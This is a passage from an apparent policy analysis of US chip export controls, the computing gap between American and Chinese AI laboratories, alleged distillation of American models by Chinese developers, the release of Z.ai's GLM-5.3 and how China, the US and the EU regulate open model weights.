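just above the limit of 4,800. At first, the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of these links matters because the chips in a training run constantly swap results. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, and Baichuan trained its second set of models on 1,024 of them. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition about links, which brought the A800 under the controls too.

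The controls also cover equipment for making advanced chips, and the department has loosened them as well as tightened them. In January 2026 it adopted a more flexible policy on licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The H200 is about three times as fast as the A100, so officials were willing to consider allowing sales to China of much better chips than those they had blocked in 2022.

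Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. In November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on "remote access" (BIS, 2026) to stop companies from getting around the controls this way. It applies to chips for any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or a few other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers who know about such use need a licence.

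Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million, on the same scale that rates an A100 at 4,992. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. GLM-130B's 768 A100s would total 3.8 million, about a third of the limit. Running at 30% of its maximum speed, a cluster at the limit could repeat GLM-130B's training in 16 days, but would need about seven months to train a model like DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule therefore still allows rented clusters large enough for serious work, but not for the largest models, which also need a lot of computing for experiments.

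It took effect on 19 November and soon affected Chinese developers. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). In late November, a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, rented for about $7.20 an hour. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

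These forecasts come from unnamed people and were made when the rule was only a week old. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect won't be visible before mid-February 2027. Enforcement will also be difficult, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a single system, and a company could try to spread its work over several that don't.

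### The compute gap and Huawei

Even before the November rule, Chinese developers had far less computing power than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. The gap with OpenAI was even wider. A shortage of chips limits how large a model a laboratory can train, how many ideas it can test and how many customers it can serve.

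Epoch AI found that the gap between American and Chinese companies in the computation used for their largest training runs had grown, though not dramatically. It tentatively guesses that the gap in total computing hasn't changed much, which would explain why Chinese models have stayed roughly the same distance behind. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese companies face export controls and a shortage of domestic chips. The longer term is harder to predict.

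Chinese companies can use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's for some of this work. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its Ascend chips in 2021, and the chips can also run finished models. Cornelißen notes that the instructions for GLM-5.3 include Ascend chips. When companies use Huawei's chips to answer customer requests, they have more Nvidia chips free for training.

Chinese developers mainly lack good chips in large numbers. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported in April 2026 that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the "scale, yield, or sophistication" it wants. (Yield is the share of chips that come out of the factory working.) The committee favours tighter controls, but Chinese companies' behaviour supports this claim. Moonshot would have had little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia if it could have bought enough equally good ones from Huawei.

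### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Critics say the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to use computation more efficiently, and they usually cite R1 as an example. Epoch AI speculates that OpenAI's o1, which R1 was meant to match, took about ten times as much computation to train.

DeepSeek had developed several methods that save computation. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a model on problems with answers that a program can check. Many earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well each attempt would turn out. GRPO does without that network. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the rest of the group:

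*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*),

where sd is the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

But DeepSeek published GRPO, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use it too. If a method makes every company twice as efficient, a company with ten times the computing power keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI says some inventions save more computation in larger training runs, which favours the companies with the most chips. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final runs, so they evidently can't avoid those experiments by copying other people's results.

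A shortage of computing power probably gave DeepSeek a reason to take risks on unusual designs, but it probably also slowed the company down overall. Nobody can know by how much, because nobody can observe what would have happened since 2022 without the controls. Z.ai's releases look like those of a company short of computing power. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November 2026, also builds on an existing model, with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5, a planned model with about 3 trillion parameters, is late. Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

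### How distillation works

A laboratory can also save computation by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original form of distillation, the developer can see the probability *p*(*v*) that the stronger model, or teacher, gives to every possible next token *v*. Training adjusts the student's probabilities *q*(*v*) to reduce

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Someone who uses a closed model usually sees only the token *y* that the teacher chose, so training has to reduce −log *q*(*y*) instead. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that happens to come from another model. Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for it, but almost everyone now uses it.

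The teacher model's reasoning is often the most useful text to copy because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, so closed developers try to protect it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" in October 2026, which prevents users from editing the earlier part of a conversation. Such edits had made the model's reasoning easier to extract.

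### The accusations of 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges, about 12 times as many, in suspected campaigns linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Part of the increase may reflect better detection.

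The US government also made accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. It says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide who is sending a request.

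Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Anthropic can see which accounts sent which requests, but not whether the senders used a given answer to train a model or only to compare models. Claims based on a model's behaviour are weaker. According to Axios, researchers at the company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond. But models can give similar answers for innocent reasons, since the web is now full of text that American models wrote. An early DeepSeek model often called itself ChatGPT, which doesn't prove much for the same reason.

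Most replies to the accusations have come from Americans, and they are more about motives than facts. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, who called the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power.

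Distillation is also a standard technique. OpenAI trains its "mini" models this way from its own larger ones, and the American open model Olmo 3 used some distillation. Critics add that American companies trained on other people's writing without asking, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. The alleged use of fraudulent accounts would still break a provider's terms, whether or not distillation itself is legal.

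### How much distillation shortens the lag

DeepSeek's own experiments show how well distillation can work. When the company trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so a very small model can't reproduce all of R1's ability. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than in general use.

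Based on this and other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broad abilities close to the frontier with several times less computation. If "several" means three to five, distillation would reduce a tenfold disadvantage in computation to between two and just over three times, which is a large benefit but not enough to close the gap.

Distillation doesn't take a huge amount of text. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. If the 200 million exchanges Anthropic reported in September averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 200 billion tokens, 50 times the amount needed for R1.

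The News International reports that in October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that they were about three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. On those figures, losing distillation could add three to six months to the gap. This is the most direct estimate available, and it comes from people who know what their own models depend on, but it is a leaked internal guess with no stated margin of error.

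Z.ai's experience suggests the same. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better protection against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* goes further than this evidence supports. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the chip rule took effect, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

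Blocking distillation also works only if every company with a strong model does it. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Those models may be less useful for distillation, but a model doesn't have to be the best to be worth distilling.

Withholding a model protects it better than screening its users, but GLM-5.3 shows that withholding has limits too. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai probably had little chance to distil it. Yet within roughly four months, GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits. Z.ai says this ability came from practice. Its AI agents built many simulated workplaces in which GLM-5.3 earned rewards for solving long tasks, including cyber tasks. Z.ai writes on its GLM-5.3 page that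 cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Distillation from other models may have helped, but laboratories also need this kind of trial and error to develop strong reasoning.

For anyone who wants American companies to slow down, it matters how much progress Chinese laboratories could make on their own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that today's lag doesn't show how the gap would change if American companies did slow down. They reason that abilities built on domestic chips, talent and data would keep growing, while those copied from American models would grow more slowly because there would be less to copy. They single out distillation because it seems important and comparatively easy to prevent.

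### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety tests. Its security partners and subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

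A delay like this lets a developer find and fix problems while it still controls the only copy. It could also let the developer cancel the release, which is worth much more, but Z.ai had already promised a date and would have had to break that promise publicly if the tests had gone badly. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before they can use the companies' most capable models for security work. The companies can keep that restriction in place for as long as they want.

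The licence also became stricter. GLM-5.2 had the plain MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai. According to Cornelißen, such a company needs the review before any commercial use. The Chinese news site ifeng reported a narrower description from Zixuan Li of Z.ai, who said the clause applies when a company that large offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Under either reading, GLM-5.3 is not open source in the strict sense, because some users need permission. It is still far less restricted than GLM-130B, which nobody could use commercially.

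The licence gives Z.ai some influence over a few very large companies, which have lawyers and reputations and could face court-ordered damages. Z.ai could use the review to insist that they screen requests for signs of hacking, which would cover many ordinary users. It could also use the review to keep competitors from selling its model cheaply. The House report treats new licences of this kind as a sign that Chinese companies have begun to charge for what they used to give away.

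A licence won't stop criminals, who are already breaking more serious laws. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it couldn't control how people would change or use the model. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions, most or all presumably on other people's accounts.

### China: rules for services, not for weights

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Publishing weights on a foreign website doesn't seem to count as a service by itself, although the large developers also run chatbots in China and have to train the models behind them to meet the rules. Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies that build a service on someone else's model were supposed to use one that the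 authorities have registered. This gave Chinese companies a reason to choose a Chinese open model over Llama.

Later documents cover severe risks more fully. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control, help with weapons, and flaws that pass from open models into the products built on them, but it is guidance and not legally binding. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A model can therefore pass a strict Chinese review and still help with hacking.

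The Chinese government could do more than any other to slow the spread of open weights, because it has authority over the companies that make the strongest ones. But it has reasons not to. The House report says China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The same report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The aim might be to keep a technological advantage rather than to prevent misuse, but the restriction would still keep the next model from foreign attackers, though perhaps not from attackers inside China.

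### The United States: five ideas and a voluntary framework

The first American export rule on model weights was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times as much as GLM-130B. No company could send them to China, and elsewhere only companies from trusted countries could store them, in data centres with strict security. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The exemption makes sense for a rule against theft, since public weights cannot be stolen, but it also allowed American developers to avoid the controls by publishing their models' weights.

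The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The chip rule of November 2026 formally repealed most of it, including the control on weights.

Officials had meanwhile looked for ways to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 they considered four, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist
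- publishing a security warning about them
- making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches
- using powers over supply chains

Colleagues who wanted to avoid regulation stopped all four. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of a crackdown, and officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with the developers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and the administration decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

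The July push for restrictions came partly from fear of hacking, which tests of Kimi K3 only partly supported. That month, American and British government institutes tested the model on 41 tasks from ExploitBench. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3, released a month later, would have been a stronger argument for restrictions.

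In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework includes an explicit statement that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A Chinese company has little to gain from cooperating with an American review.

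It's also unclear how much the Entity List would achieve. Zhipu is already on it, yet the American company Hugging Face hosts GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. The list mainly restricts what American companies may send to Zhipu, such as chips. Being listed might deter cautious companies from using a developer's model, and sanctions could go further by banning payments and business dealings. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban on downloadable weights nearly impossible to enforce.

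The House report contrasts open-weight models with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A ban would therefore mostly affect companies that try to follow the law. It might reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little about hacking.

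The report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, which an American ban on using DeepSeek would hardly have stopped. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attack appears more serious than most earlier recorded misuse of Chinese open models, though the public reports don't establish whether another model would have worked as well.

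### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates the publication of models, including foreign ones that developers offer in Europe. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide most of the documentation, but they must still meet the copyright and training-data requirements.

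The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

This threshold can miss important models. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pre-training would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens. R1, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below it. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, which would be the better test for GLM-5.3. Even without that classification, GLM-5.3 might lose the open-source exemption, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain scale.

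The Act lets the Commission fine developers and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A fine might persuade a company with European customers to test its next model more carefully. But recalling open weights could remove only the official download page.

### Two closed models, withdrawn and restored

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The government needed to deal with only one company, which ran the models on computers it controlled.

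Supporters of withholding weights want someone to have this power, and supporters of publishing them fear it. The same order would protect the public if a model turned out to be dangerous, and would stop a hospital from using a harmless one if officials were wrong. Neither could happen with GLM-5.3. The US government could ask Hugging Face to delete the page, and Z.ai might agree, but anyone with a copy could upload the model to a server in another country the same day.
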